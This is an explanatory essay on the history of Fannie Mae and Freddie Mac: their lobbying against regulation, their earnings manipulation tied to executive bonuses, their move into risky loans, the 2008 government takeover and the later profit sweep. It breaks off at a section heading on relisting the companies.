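The government could have limited Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's portfolios or charged them a fee for the guarantee, which would have shrunk the subsidy they kept. For most of two decades the companies prevented this, largely because their housing mission gave them arguments and allies that an ordinary lender would have lacked. Much of the evidence comes from Fannie Mae's emails and memos, which its regulator published after an accounting scandal.

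### A regulator that depended on Congress

In 1992 Congress passed the Federal Housing Enterprises Financial Safety and Soundness Act, which split supervision of the companies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) oversaw their housing mission, and a new office inside HUD, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), oversaw their finances. The act set the thin capital minimums of 2.5% and 0.45%. It also directed OFHEO to add a requirement based on a stress test, which calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of severe losses. According to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002.

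Fannie Mae had helped to weaken OFHEO before it opened. Congress limited the agency's powers and made its budget subject to a yearly vote, and OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes these provisions as a key political victory for the company. The yearly vote meant that OFHEO could lose money whenever it displeased the companies' allies in Congress. In January 2000 a Fannie Mae executive sent the chief executive, Franklin Raines, a list of things to ask for that included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process".

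Fannie Mae also disputed most of what OFHEO tried to do, and its lawyers routinely claimed that the office lacked the authority to do it. In 1997 the company protested because OFHEO staff had presented research papers without showing them to it first. It objected when OFHEO wanted to hire outside consultants, including an expert on executive pay. When OFHEO gave Congress figures on what Fannie Mae paid its executives, the company suggested that members of Congress who made them public could face criminal sanctions.

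Fannie Mae's executives and lawyers also tried to set other agencies against OFHEO. In 2001 an outside lawyer for the company asked whether HUD might take a legal dispute over the stress-test rule to the Justice Department. OFHEO concluded that management wanted the office to rely so heavily on Fannie Mae's information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. Daniel Mudd, then chief operating officer, wrote to Raines in November 2004 that Fannie Mae used to "be able to write, or have written, rules that worked for us".

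### The housing mission as a political defence

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent heavily on lobbying, and according to the Furman Center article, their combined spending in 2005 put them among the five largest lobbying organisations in the country. Fannie Mae also ran partnership offices nationwide, which gave members of Congress a share of the credit for housing projects in their districts.

Unlike most large companies that lobby, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could claim to be doing the government's work. OFHEO found that Fannie Mae's executives presented it as a private firm with essentially the same goals as the government, so that whatever was good for Fannie Mae was good for housing and the nation. This was partly true, because the companies did lower mortgage rates. But by Passmore's estimate they lowered them only slightly, so shareholders would have borne most of the cost of tighter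 rules. Lobbyists could easily leave this out, and it was hard to explain to home buyers. Thomas Stanton, in *Lessons from Public Administration*, recalls that whenever someone proposed higher capital standards, constituents flooded Capitol Hill.

Koppell (2001), in *Hybrid Organizations and the Alignment of Interests*, used the 1992 overhaul as a case study and argued that GSEs owe their political influence to the features that set them apart from both agencies and ordinary companies. They can spend their profits on lobbying, as federal agencies cannot, while pointing to a charter from Congress that ordinary companies lack. Koppell added that the GSEs could manipulate how the interests around them lined up, so their broad support in Congress was partly their own work.

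Koppell's *Regulating hybrids* (2009) describes a second difficulty. When a government gives a task to a hybrid, it splits a responsibility that a single agency used to hold between the company that does the work and a regulator that oversees it. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, oversight was also split, with one body responsible for the housing mission and another for the companies' solvency. Neither could decide whether the benefit to home buyers was worth the risk to taxpayers.

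In Stanton's account, a GSE's survival depends on the law that created it, so it chooses its leaders largely for their political skill. Raines, for example, had been the White House budget director. Government backing and low capital requirements let the companies grow until they dominated the mortgage market. Their size gave them political power, which they used to keep the capital requirements low. They were also harder to regulate because there were only two of them, and both opposed the regulator. Stanton had warned of the danger in a 1991 book, and in *Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2009) he blamed political forces for leading many legislators to neglect such warnings.

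On these accounts the companies escaped control by the government as well as by lenders, who expected a rescue.

### A paper that put the public's risk near zero

Fannie Mae also commissioned research. In March 2002 it published *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002), which estimated what the implicit guarantee might cost the government. Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. The paper put the chance of conditions as bad as those in OFHEO's stress test below one in 500,000. At those odds, the government's expected cost of covering $1 trillion in debt in full would be $2 million.

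The result depended on both companies always holding enough capital to pass the stress test, and on OFHEO enforcing the test effectively. If so, they could fail only in conditions worse than those in the test, and the chance of failure could not exceed the chance of such conditions. The calculation therefore required only an estimate of how unlikely the test's conditions were, with no examination of the companies' mortgages.

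Those conditions were severe. The interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds had to rise or fall by as much as six percentage points within a year and stay there for nine more. At the same time, mortgages across the country had to lose as much as loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where lenders lost 9.4% over ten years. Stiglitz and colleagues used monthly interest rates from 1958 to 2000 to generate three million possible futures. When the futures started from recent conditions, only 65 included a fall in rates as large as the test's, none included a rise as large, and none met all the test's conditions.

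The zero was weak evidence that the companies were safe. Counting every possible starting point, the fall in rates occurred in 49,777 of the three million simulated futures, or about 1.7%, and lasted for the full period in 29,709. The count dropped to zero only when the gaps between short-term and long-term rates also had to stay within 10% of the test's pattern. A company can fail under many patterns of interest rates, so the rarity of this one is a poor guide to how likely failure was. The data on mortgage losses were also limited to the years since 1983.

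The authors discussed some of these weaknesses. They accepted that very rare events are hard to analyse, and that their method would understate the risk if OFHEO enforced the standard badly. But they thought on-site examiners and an additional 30% capital cushion gave enough protection, and that the cost would still be modest if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

At first the capital assumption seemed to hold. In June 2002 OFHEO (2002) announced that both companies had passed the stress test, which its director, Armando Falcon, called "a success". It reported that Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion of capital against a requirement of $20.2 billion, and Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion against $5.7 billion. Frame and colleagues found that both companies' reported capital exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters in which it applied, up to June 2008. In September 2008 the government judged them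 insolvent and took control.

The companies had met the standard, but the standard measured the wrong amount. Frame and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, rebuilt OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, and found two main faults:

- OFHEO estimated how often borrowers would default from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated the estimates. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.
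- The test assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, and would rise for the first two and a half years. They actually fell by 18%.

The law contributed to the first fault by requiring OFHEO to publish the whole model, which made every change a slow administrative process. Publication also let the companies see exactly what they had to pass. The law also required the test to assume that the companies would take on no new business during the ten years, and Congress asked the Congressional Budget Office (2003) whether this was sensible. Because of this assumption, the test could not show the effects of the companies' next purchases, and the loans that contributed most to their collapse dated from 2007 and 2008.

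Frame and colleagues estimated that a regularly updated model that also used borrowers' credit scores would have shown a shortage of capital a year earlier. If that model had used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. They did not fault OFHEO merely because house prices fell further than its scenario assumed, since a test harsh enough to rule out failure might not be worth imposing.

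Fannie Mae's reported capital was itself unreliable. Its corrected accounts showed that it had fallen short of the simpler legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. Econlib (2009) reported that Fannie Mae later removed the Stiglitz paper from its website.

### Two companies that smoothed their profits

Freddie Mac's scandal came first. In 2003 it had to restate its accounts after an internal investigation by the law firm Baker Botts found that it had misapplied accounting rules. It had been smoothing its earnings by shifting income and expenses between periods so that profits seemed to grow steadily. Inman's *Fannie Mae may have manipulated earnings* (2004) reported that Freddie Mac had accumulated undisclosed profits. Holding back profit in good years gave it a reserve for bad ones, so the misreporting made the company look less profitable as well as less volatile.

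Fannie Mae's managers told their board that the company did not share Freddie Mac's problems, but some employees disagreed. In August 2003 Roger Barnes, a manager in the controller's office, alleged that colleagues were manipulating the accounts. Internal auditors found no adequate documentation for a $6.5 million adjustment he had questioned. But according to OFHEO, the company's general counsel wrongly told the board's audit committee that the allegations had no merit and that Barnes was satisfied. When Barnes threatened to sue as a whistleblower, Fannie Mae settled for $1 million and about $500,000 in stock. Another employee, Michelle Skinner, read the Baker Botts report on Freddie Mac and told Mudd that her reaction to several sentences was "wow, that sure sounds familiar".

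Fannie Mae had a commercial reason to smooth its profits. Its chief financial officer, Timothy Howard, told the board that the company's tie to the government gave it unmatched access to cheap money, and that it had to be, and look like, a low-risk company to make the most of this. Steady profit growth would persuade investors that it was low-risk. Smoothing profits therefore helped protect the borrowing advantage that its portfolio business depended on, and supported the political claim that the company posed no danger to taxpayers.

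Fannie Mae's business was more volatile than its image as a company with almost no risk. It protected itself against only 50% to 60% of the risk that homeowners would repay their loans early, and it lost billions of dollars when interest rates fell in 2002. In 2005, one of its executives told the board that its accumulated accounting income before the restatement had exceeded its true economic return by $12 billion. OFHEO did not think these losses were large enough to threaten the company's survival.

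### How Fannie Mae hit its 1998 bonus target

Fannie Mae based its bonuses on earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Each year the board set an EPS range over which bonuses rose from the lowest payout to the highest. In 2001 that range was only 5.5 cents wide, roughly 1% of that year's EPS, so a small accounting change could have a large effect on pay.

In August 1998 the company's president, Lawrence Small, warned Raines that EPS was heading for $3.21. That would satisfy investors but reduce bonuses, which reached their maximum at $3.23. Small expected to reach $3.21 with help from what he called the "non-recurring earnings piggy bank".

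When Fannie Mae bought a mortgage for more than its face value, it spread the extra cost over the loan's expected life. When interest rates fell, more homeowners refinanced and their loans ended sooner, so the company had to recognise about $440 million of these costs at once. If it had done so, EPS would have dropped below the bottom of the range and senior executives would have received no bonuses.

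After the year had ended, but before the company closed its books, the controller had three alternatives drawn up, each of which reached the maximum. Senior managers met to choose one, with Raines in the chair. As OFHEO reconstructed it, they got there in three steps:

1. They recorded only $240 million of the $440 million. The outside auditor, KPMG, thought they should record all of it, but still approved the accounts.
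2. They brought forward a change in the accounting for housing tax credits that they had planned for 1999, which added nearly $109 million after tax.
3. On 9 January 1999 they moved $3.9 million from a reserve account into 1998 income.

Earnings per share were $3.2309. OFHEO concluded that without the last entry the company would have missed the maximum. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Fannie Mae had overstated its pre-tax income by $199 million by recording too little of the cost. Fannie Mae settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

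The match in 1998 was not a one-off:

| Year | EPS needed for the maximum bonus | EPS that Fannie Mae reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.480 | $2.4764 |
| 1997 | $2.840 | $2.8325 |
| 1998 | $3.230 | $3.2309 |
| 1999 | $3.690 | $3.7199 |
| 2000 | $4.274 | $4.2874 |

The cap on bonuses explains why the company rarely beat its target by much. Profit above the maximum earned executives nothing that year, but it could help them reach the next year's target. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae* makes the same point. In December 2000, with the target within reach, Howard wrote that he assumed the company would prefer a small extraordinary loss to a modest gain. Share buybacks also helped by making EPS grow faster than profit. Howard's notes for a 1996 board meeting projected that profit would grow by a little under 10% a year and EPS by nearly 12%.

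### How much pay depended on the figure

In 1999 Raines committed the company to doubling EPS in five years, from $3.23 to $6.46, and the board promised stock options to all employees if it succeeded. The head of internal audit told the staff responsible for checking the accounts that "you must have 6.46 branded in your brains" and reminded them that they all stood to make money if the company met the target. Fannie Mae reached it in 2003. By then the annual bonus pool had grown to $65.1 million, from $8.5 million ten years earlier.

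OFHEO calculated that more than $52 million of the roughly $90 million that Raines received from 1998 to 2003 depended on EPS: $16.1 million in annual bonuses, $32.4 million in shares awarded for three-year performance and $4.4 million from the options. The $32.4 million is arguable, because EPS counted for only half of the three-year goals, and the rest concerned strategy, including access to affordable housing. If only half of those shares count, about $37 million depended on EPS, or 41% of the total instead of 59%. But the three-year awards always paid out at or near the maximum. Four other top executives received 56% of their pay from the same plans.

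Fannie Mae's hybrid form cannot fully explain its accounting manipulation, because ordinary companies have also manipulated profits to raise executives' pay. A review that the company commissioned in 2003 found that many comparable firms avoided relying on a single measure to set pay. But the hybrid form did give lenders less reason to question the accounts.

### The fight over the examination

OFHEO opened a special examination of Fannie Mae in 2003, after Freddie Mac's restatement, and Fannie Mae tried to discredit the agency. In April 2004 HUD's inspector general received a request from Congress to investigate whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information. OFHEO later found an almost identical draft on Fannie Mae's computers, and the company's head of government relations admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had generated the request. In autumn 2004 Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to have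 Congress withhold $10 million from OFHEO until its director, Armando Falcon, was replaced. Congress dropped that provision but kept a non-binding call for his dismissal.

OFHEO published its first findings in September 2004. Fannie Mae insisted that OFHEO had no authority to judge its accounting and wanted the SEC to decide. The company had voluntarily registered its shares with the SEC in 2002, which had improved its image. In December 2004 the SEC agreed with OFHEO and ordered Fannie Mae to correct its accounts for 2002 to mid-2004. Raines and Howard left. By May 2006 OFHEO estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion, and the company expected the corrections, investigations and lawsuits to cost more than $1.3 billion in 2005 and 2006.

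Fannie Mae had tried to have OFHEO's director removed, so OFHEO's judgements of the company's motives need some caution. In 2012 a federal judge rejected shareholders' fraud claims against Raines for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive. The accounting findings are more reliable because the SEC reached them too. The case also qualifies Stanton's claim that GSEs can dominate almost any regulator. OFHEO did force a correction, but it needed the support of the SEC, a much larger agency that supervised thousands of other companies and did not depend on the goodwill of Fannie Mae's allies in the same way.

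In May 2006, OFHEO (2006) announced that Fannie Mae would pay a combined penalty of $400 million to settle with both agencies and would change its practices. Because the company paid the penalty, the cost fell on its shareholders, whose stock had already lost tens of billions of dollars in value.

### What Congress did before 2008

Congress did not change the law in response to the scandals. In 2003 it considered a bill to move supervision from OFHEO to the Treasury, but the bill never passed. The Federal Reserve and the Bush administration then backed legislation to limit the portfolios, which failed in July 2005, seven months after the SEC had ordered Fannie Mae to correct its accounts. The Furman Center article attributes the failure to opposition in Congress and the companies' lobbying power. Congress still had to approve OFHEO's budget each year, and the capital minimums stayed at the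 levels it had set in 1992.

In May 2007 the House passed a bill to reform supervision of the companies, according to Stanton's testimony to the House Oversight Committee, but the House and Senate did not agree on a law until July 2008. That law replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator only weeks before the companies failed. Stanton noted that Congress still withheld some of the authority over safety and soundness that bank regulators had long had.

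## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: risky lending, the 2008 rescue and government control since

While Fannie Mae was correcting its accounts, it and Freddie Mac were also losing market share. Their share of new American mortgages fell from 57% in 2003 to 37% in 2006, according to *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (Lockhart, 2010). Lockhart had taken charge of OFHEO in May 2006.

Most of the lost business went to private securitisers, chiefly investment banks, which pooled mortgages and sold investors securities without a guarantee from either company. These private securities funded more than a third of mortgages between 2004 and 2006, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015). Many of the pools held subprime mortgages, made to borrowers with poor credit records, or Alt-A mortgages, often made with little proof of the borrower's income.

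The accounting scandals also reduced the companies' market share. From 2004, OFHEO required both to hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum, and in 2006 it froze the size of their portfolios.

### Fannie Mae's choice in 2005

Countrywide, Fannie Mae's largest supplier of mortgages, loosened its lending standards so far that Fannie Mae would not buy the new loans, and began to sell a much larger share of its mortgages elsewhere. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, described what Fannie Mae did next in a case study of the company.

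At a strategy meeting in June 2005, Thomas Lund, Fannie Mae's head of single-family lending, told senior colleagues that they faced "two stark choices". They could stay the course, which would protect the quality of their loans and preserve capital but lose them volume, earnings and the goodwill of lenders, or they could "meet the market where the market is". Lund acknowledged that Fannie Mae had little experience with the new kinds of credit risk, and that the price might not be high enough to make them worth taking.

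In July, Citibank executives told Fannie Mae's board that the company could not keep its current strategy and proposed that it guarantee subprime and Alt-A loans. Citibank stood to gain because it was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae. Over the next two years, it more than tripled its sales of interest-only mortgages to the company.

Lund told the commission that the board chose to stay the course for the time being while preparing to compete with Wall Street. Internal reports show that the company was already buying more high-risk loans by September 2005. Daniel Mudd, who had succeeded Raines as chief executive, explained the thinking to the commission: "If you're not relevant, you're unprofitable, and you're not serving the mission." By this argument, the mission and the profits both depended on market share, so the mission gave managers no reason to hold back from buying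 riskier loans.

The loosening appears in some measures of risk but not in others:

| New mortgages bought or guaranteed | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae: loan of 90% or more of the home's value | 7% | 16% |
| Freddie Mac: loan of 90% or more of the home's value | 5% | 11% |
| Fannie Mae: borrower's credit score below 660 | 14% | 18% |

The credit scores changed less than the last row suggests. Many people with good credit refinanced in 2003, which made that year's share unusually low, and it had also been 18% in 2001. Lockhart pointed out that the share stayed remarkably steady while subprime loans grew to almost a third of the market. The added risk came from smaller down payments and loan features such as interest-only periods. Frame and colleagues think even the down-payment figures understate the change, because many buyers took out a second loan that the companies did not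 know about.

Both companies also bought securities backed by other firms' subprime and Alt-A loans. By the end of 2007, they held more than $300 billion of private mortgage securities, mostly in the highest-rated classes. Freddie Mac relied more on these securities, while Fannie Mae held more whole loans. *GSEs Shift Gears in 2005* (Inside Mortgage Finance, January 2006) reported that the two were investing heavily in this market and still losing market share.

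Lenders had to buy back any mortgage that broke the companies' rules, but Lockhart also said the companies were slow to enforce this because they feared offending large customers such as Countrywide.

Alt-A, subprime and other high-risk loans made up 24% of Fannie Mae's loans but caused 69% of its credit losses in 2009, chairman Phil Angelides said at a commission hearing covered by National Mortgage News. Relative to their share of the total, these loans lost about seven times as much as the rest. Mudd replied that Fannie Mae's Alt-A loans had still performed twice as well as those packaged by Wall Street.

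The companies had very little capital to absorb such losses. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Fannie Mae had just over $45 billion of core capital, the measure used in the legal minimum, at the end of 2007, and Freddie Mac had just under $38 billion. Those amounts were 1.51% and 1.74% of the mortgages and other assets they owned or guaranteed, or leverage of about 60 to 1. The hypothetical firm whose owners preferred the risky project had leverage of 33 to 1.

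### Growing while the losses mounted

In the summer of 2007 investors stopped buying private mortgage securities, and lenders turned back to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gap between rates on jumbo mortgages, which the companies could not buy, and conforming loans, which they could, rose from about 0.25 to about 1 percentage point. By the last quarter of the year the companies were financing 75% of new mortgages, twice their share in 2006.

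Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been created for this kind of emergency, and they and their supporters in Congress pressed OFHEO to remove the limits on their growth. OFHEO refused in August 2007, loosened the portfolio limits slightly in September and lifted them in February 2008. In March it cut the extra capital requirement from 30% to 20%, and the companies promised in return to raise new capital. Congress temporarily raised the conforming loan limit to as much as $729,750. In the year to June 2008 the companies added more than $600 billion of mortgage exposure and lost $14.2 billion.

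Lockhart defends these decisions by arguing that the companies already owned or guaranteed some $5 trillion of mortgages, so pulling back would have lowered house prices further and increased their losses. This is plausible, but it also means that by 2008 the regulator could no longer restrain them without deepening the fall in house prices. Lockhart thought that capital requirements should rise when house prices climb far above their trend, so that the companies would enter a slump with capital to draw on.

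Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion from investors in May 2008. Freddie Mac had to wait because it was still registering with the SEC. When Lockhart met its directors and bankers in August, it was clear that nobody would invest.

In the same month both companies reported having more capital than the law required. Much of it was deferred tax assets, which are past losses and other items that a company can use to reduce tax on future profits. These assets are worth little to a company that expects no profits soon, and bank regulators would not have counted them as capital.

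| June 2008, $ billion | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as reported | 41.2 | 12.9 |
| Deferred tax assets | 20.6 | 18.4 |
| Capital without them | 20.6 | −5.5 |

Together, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported capital equal to about 1% of their mortgage exposure. Frame and colleagues argue that both were insolvent in economic terms, since their reserves for future defaults were probably also too small.

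### The September 2008 takeover

The companies' shares traded between $25 and $30 in April 2008 but were below $10 by mid-July. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, asked Congress for authority to invest unlimited sums in the companies, reasoning that if investors knew he had this power, he might never need to use it. Congress agreed in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July.

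The act replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), under Lockhart. The FHFA could set capital requirements itself, did not depend on Congress for its yearly budget, and took over supervision of the housing mission from HUD. It could also put a failed GSE into receivership, which means dividing its losses among shareholders and creditors and winding up the old company. This gave it most of the powers OFHEO had lacked, but it had no time to use them in supervising the companies. On 6 September, 38 days after the president signed the act, both boards consented to conservatorship. The FHFA took over the powers of the directors and shareholders and replaced both chief executives, while the companies kept operating.

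Officials considered receivership but rejected it. They did not know how large the losses would be, so a reorganised company might have failed again. The FHFA would have had one business day to decide how to treat each firm that had derivatives contracts with the companies, and those firms might have cancelled their contracts. The law would also have required the FHFA to sell the successor companies within five years. Conservatorship left the long-term decision to Congress, and Paulson described it as a "time out".

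On its own, a change of management would not have reassured lenders. The Treasury therefore signed an agreement with each company on these terms:

- The Treasury pays in cash whenever the company's liabilities exceed its assets. The limit was $100 billion for each company, then $200 billion, and then, until the end of 2012, there was none.
- In return it gets senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of all other shares but behind every lender, and which paid a dividend of 10% a year.
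- It also gets the right to buy 79.9% of the company's common stock.
- It may charge a fee for its commitment. It never collected one.
- The company had to shrink its portfolio by at least 10% a year from 2010 until it was below $250 billion.

Officials chose a 79.9% stake because at 80% the government would have had to add the company's debts to its own accounts. The government had moved Fannie Mae into private ownership in 1968 for much the same reason, and in 2008 it again kept the debt off its books while backing it.

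The announcement reassured lenders at first. On the next trading day, the extra interest that investors demanded on Fannie Mae's five-year debt over Treasury bonds fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Rates on conforming mortgages fell by about 0.4 percentage points within a week. The companies' borrowing costs rose again when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed later that month. Those costs returned to normal only after the Federal Reserve announced in November that it would buy up to $600 billion of the companies' debt and mortgage securities.

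### Who paid

| Group | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Shares fell below $1, from $60 a year earlier, and later left the New York Stock Exchange |
| Holders of older preferred stock | Lost nearly everything; several community banks got into difficulty as a result |
| Holders of subordinated debt | Kept receiving their payments |
| Holders of ordinary bonds and mortgage securities | Kept receiving their payments |
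| The Treasury | Paid in $187.5 billion between 2008 and 2011 |

Every prospectus warned that the government did not guarantee the bonds, but investors who ignored the warning turned out to be right. By 2008 a default would have done great damage. Banks, insurers and securities dealers held large amounts of the companies' debt and used it as collateral for short-term loans. Foreign official institutions, mainly central banks, held almost $1 trillion. Paulson wrote in a memoir that he had learned that Russian officials had suggested to China that the two countries sell their holdings together, to force the United States to support the companies openly. A default might even have made investors doubt the government's own debt.

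Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had issued subordinated debt partly because its holders, who are repaid after other lenders, should watch a company closely and charge more when it takes risks. But these holders lost nothing in the rescue because, Lockhart testified, wiping out their debt would have counted as a default on the companies' other debt. Frame and colleagues thought some losses might have been useful as a sign to investors in similar institutions that such debt is risky.

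Shareholders lost almost everything, which preserved some of the deterrent effect of franchise value. But that deterrent had failed this time, and many earlier shareholders had collected dividends for years and sold their shares before 2008.

### Where the losses came from

The companies lost $266 billion between 2008 and 2011. Credit guarantees on single-family mortgages, including mortgages in their own portfolios, accounted for about $215 billion of this, nearly all of it money set aside for defaults. This loss equaled roughly 4% of the $5.2 trillion of mortgages that they owned or guaranteed. The law required them to hold capital of at least 0.45% against guarantees. Dividends to the Treasury accounted for another $36 billion, so almost a fifth of the public money went back to the government. The investment portfolios lost $83 billion in 2008 but made $2 billion over the four years as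 a whole.

The guarantee business was a larger danger than the portfolios, although it required less capital. Before 2008 the Federal Reserve and other critics had considered it safer and had worried mostly about the portfolios and their exposure to interest rates.

The loans behind the losses dated mostly from 2005 to 2008. People still disagree about why the companies bought them.

### The dispute over housing goals

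In 1992 Congress told HUD to set goals for the share of the companies' purchases that financed housing for lower-income households and underserved areas. HUD raised the main goal, for households with low and moderate incomes, from 40% of purchases in 1996 to 55% in 2007. People disagree about whether these goals or the pursuit of profit led the companies into risky loans.

The commission split three ways in January 2011 (R Street Institute, 2018). Its six Democratic appointees wrote the majority report. Three of the four Republican appointees wrote one dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote another.

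The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "contributed to the crisis, but were not a primary cause". They found that the companies had followed Wall Street into risky lending and relaxed their standards to meet investors' growth expectations, regain market share and keep executives' pay high. They also found that the housing goals had contributed "only marginally". The companies' mortgage securities had kept their value, the majority noted, and their loans had defaulted much less often than privately securitised loans to borrowers with similar credit scores.

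The comparison of defaults is the better of these two points. The securities kept their value because the government stood behind them, so their price is weak evidence of the quality of the loans inside. The default rates show that the companies' loans were safer than their competitors', but not that their lending was prudent, given how little capital they had.

Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, called government housing policy the "sine qua non" of the crisis. In this account, the housing goals and other federal programmes forced lenders to compete for borrowers with below-median incomes, and standards fell across the market. By 2008 there were 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. Other countries had housing bubbles of similar size without a comparable collapse, and Wallison argued that the United States differed in the poor quality of its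 loans. Wallison (2011), *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, attributes 12 million of the risky loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and another 7.2 million to other federal programmes or lenders under federal pressure. That leaves 7.8 million for everyone else, but these loans were larger and made up $1.9 trillion of the $4.6 trillion total.

The numbers came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae, who counted loans as risky by their features, such as a low credit score, even when the lender had not sold them as subprime. Min, in *Faulty Conclusions Based on Shoddy Foundations*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, rejected Pinto's findings as false. The default data give this objection some support. If loans with similar scores defaulted far less often at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than in private pools,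 adding the two together exaggerates the companies' part in the collapse. Even the other dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, thought poorly designed housing policy was only one of several contributors.

The timing also fits poorly with Wallison's argument. Private securitisers, who had no goals to meet, led the move into subprime lending while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were losing market share. The goal rose for a decade, so it does not easily explain a change that came mainly after 2004. Nor does it easily explain why the share of Fannie Mae's new loans with low credit scores was the same in 2007 as in 2001.

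But the goals had some influence. Lockhart said both chief executives had described missing them as one of their worst fears, because it would have angered the companies' supporters in Congress. HUD also let the companies count the mortgages behind private subprime securities towards the goals, which gave them a second reason to buy securities they already thought profitable. The purchases alone don't show which reason mattered more.

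Economists have tried to separate the two by using the cut-offs in the rules. One of the goals covered mortgages in certain census tracts, defined largely as those with a median income of at most 90% of the surrounding area's median. Tracts just over the line did not count, although they were otherwise much like those just under it. If the goals drove risky lending, there should have been more loans, and worse ones, just under the line. Neil Bhutta, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that the goal had only a small effect on the companies' purchases. Robert Avery and Kenneth Brevoort found no sign that the goal had worsened delinquencies or loan quality.

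These studies are the most direct test of the goals because they do not rely on anyone's account of their own motives. However, they measure only differences between neighbouring tracts. If Fannie Mae had lowered its standards everywhere to meet its goals, loans on both sides of the line would have got worse together and the comparison would not have detected the change. The largest goal also depended on the borrower's income, not the tract. The studies therefore make it unlikely that the goals steered bad loans into particular neighbourhoods, but they do not rule out a general effect.

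The evidence that profit and market share were motives comes mostly from the companies' own documents. Lund's 2005 presentation was about volume, earnings and customers. Just before the takeover, the FHFA wrote that Fannie Mae's plans to meet market-share targets had led it to buy more high-risk products, which conflicted with prudent credit risk management. Lockhart was surprised that the directors of both companies believed their only duty was to shareholders, despite the charter. The evidence on pay is weaker than the majority suggests. After the accounting scandals, both companies based bonuses on broader measures that gave less weight to earnings, and executives' options and warrants ended up worth far less than the companies had reported.

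Lockhart called the goals, the pursuit of market share and the pursuit of short-term profit all major reasons for the lower standards. As the former regulator, Lockhart had an interest in spreading the blame, but this combined account fits the evidence better than Wallison's. Competition explains the timing, and the goals gave the companies a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. Frame and colleagues likewise describe the goals as "political cover" for taking more risk.

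The implicit guarantee explains Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's leverage better than their choice of loans, since private securitisers without any guarantee chose worse loans. Lenders who expected a rescue let the companies operate at leverage of 60 to 1, so even loans better than the market's could ruin them. Competition had also reduced the franchise value that gave shareholders a reason to be careful.

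### Government control and the profit sweep

The companies' share of the mortgage market grew under conservatorship. They guaranteed about 60% of new mortgages in the years after 2008, and by 2013 they owned or guaranteed 47% of outstanding single-family mortgage debt, up from 40% in 2007. They also charged more to guarantee loans. Fannie Mae's average fee on new loans rose from 0.21% in early 2009 to 0.63% in early 2014. Congress had ordered 0.10 percentage points of that increase to help fund a payroll tax cut, so home buyers were helping to pay for an unrelated policy through their mortgages.

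The companies' public mission and their finances continued to conflict under government control. In 2010 the Treasury added an option to its programme for struggling borrowers under which lenders would forgive part of the debt. The FHFA kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac out of it, arguing that this would encourage other borrowers to default. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, later wrote, "It was amazing how little actual authority we had over Fannie and Freddie." The FHFA's legal duty was to conserve the companies' assets, and it put that duty ahead of the wider housing recovery.

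The Treasury's 10% dividend on $187.5 billion came to almost $19 billion a year, nearly twice the companies' combined pre-tax profit in 2005. In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the dividend with what became known as the profit sweep, which required each company to hand over all its profits except a small reserve. The Treasury said it wanted to "expedite the wind down" of both companies.

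House prices were already recovering, and the sweep soon yielded far more than the dividend would have. Once the companies expected profits again, their deferred tax assets regained their value, which gave Fannie Mae a profit of $58.7 billion in one quarter of 2013. The companies paid the Treasury $130 billion that year. By the end of 2014 their payments had reached $225.5 billion, about $38 billion more than they had drawn.

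Shareholders said that the companies had repaid their debt. Frame and colleagues disagreed, because the Treasury had taken an enormous risk in 2008 for which any private investor would have demanded a high return. The companies had also kept borrowing cheaply because of the government's support, and had never paid the commitment fee. These points justify a large payment to taxpayers, but they do not by themselves show that taking every future dollar of profit was the right price.

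Shareholders sued, with little success for years. In September 2014 Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed several of their claims, ruling that the 2008 act let the FHFA and the Treasury change the terms. The Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator. In August 2023 a jury in Lamberth's court accepted a narrower claim, that the sweep had breached the companies' implied contract with their shareholders, and awarded them about $612 million, a small fraction of what the Treasury had collected through the sweep. By then the sweep was no longer in force. In 2019 the Treasury had begun to let the companies keep profits and rebuild their capital, in exchange for a larger claim on them.

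### The attempt to list the companies again

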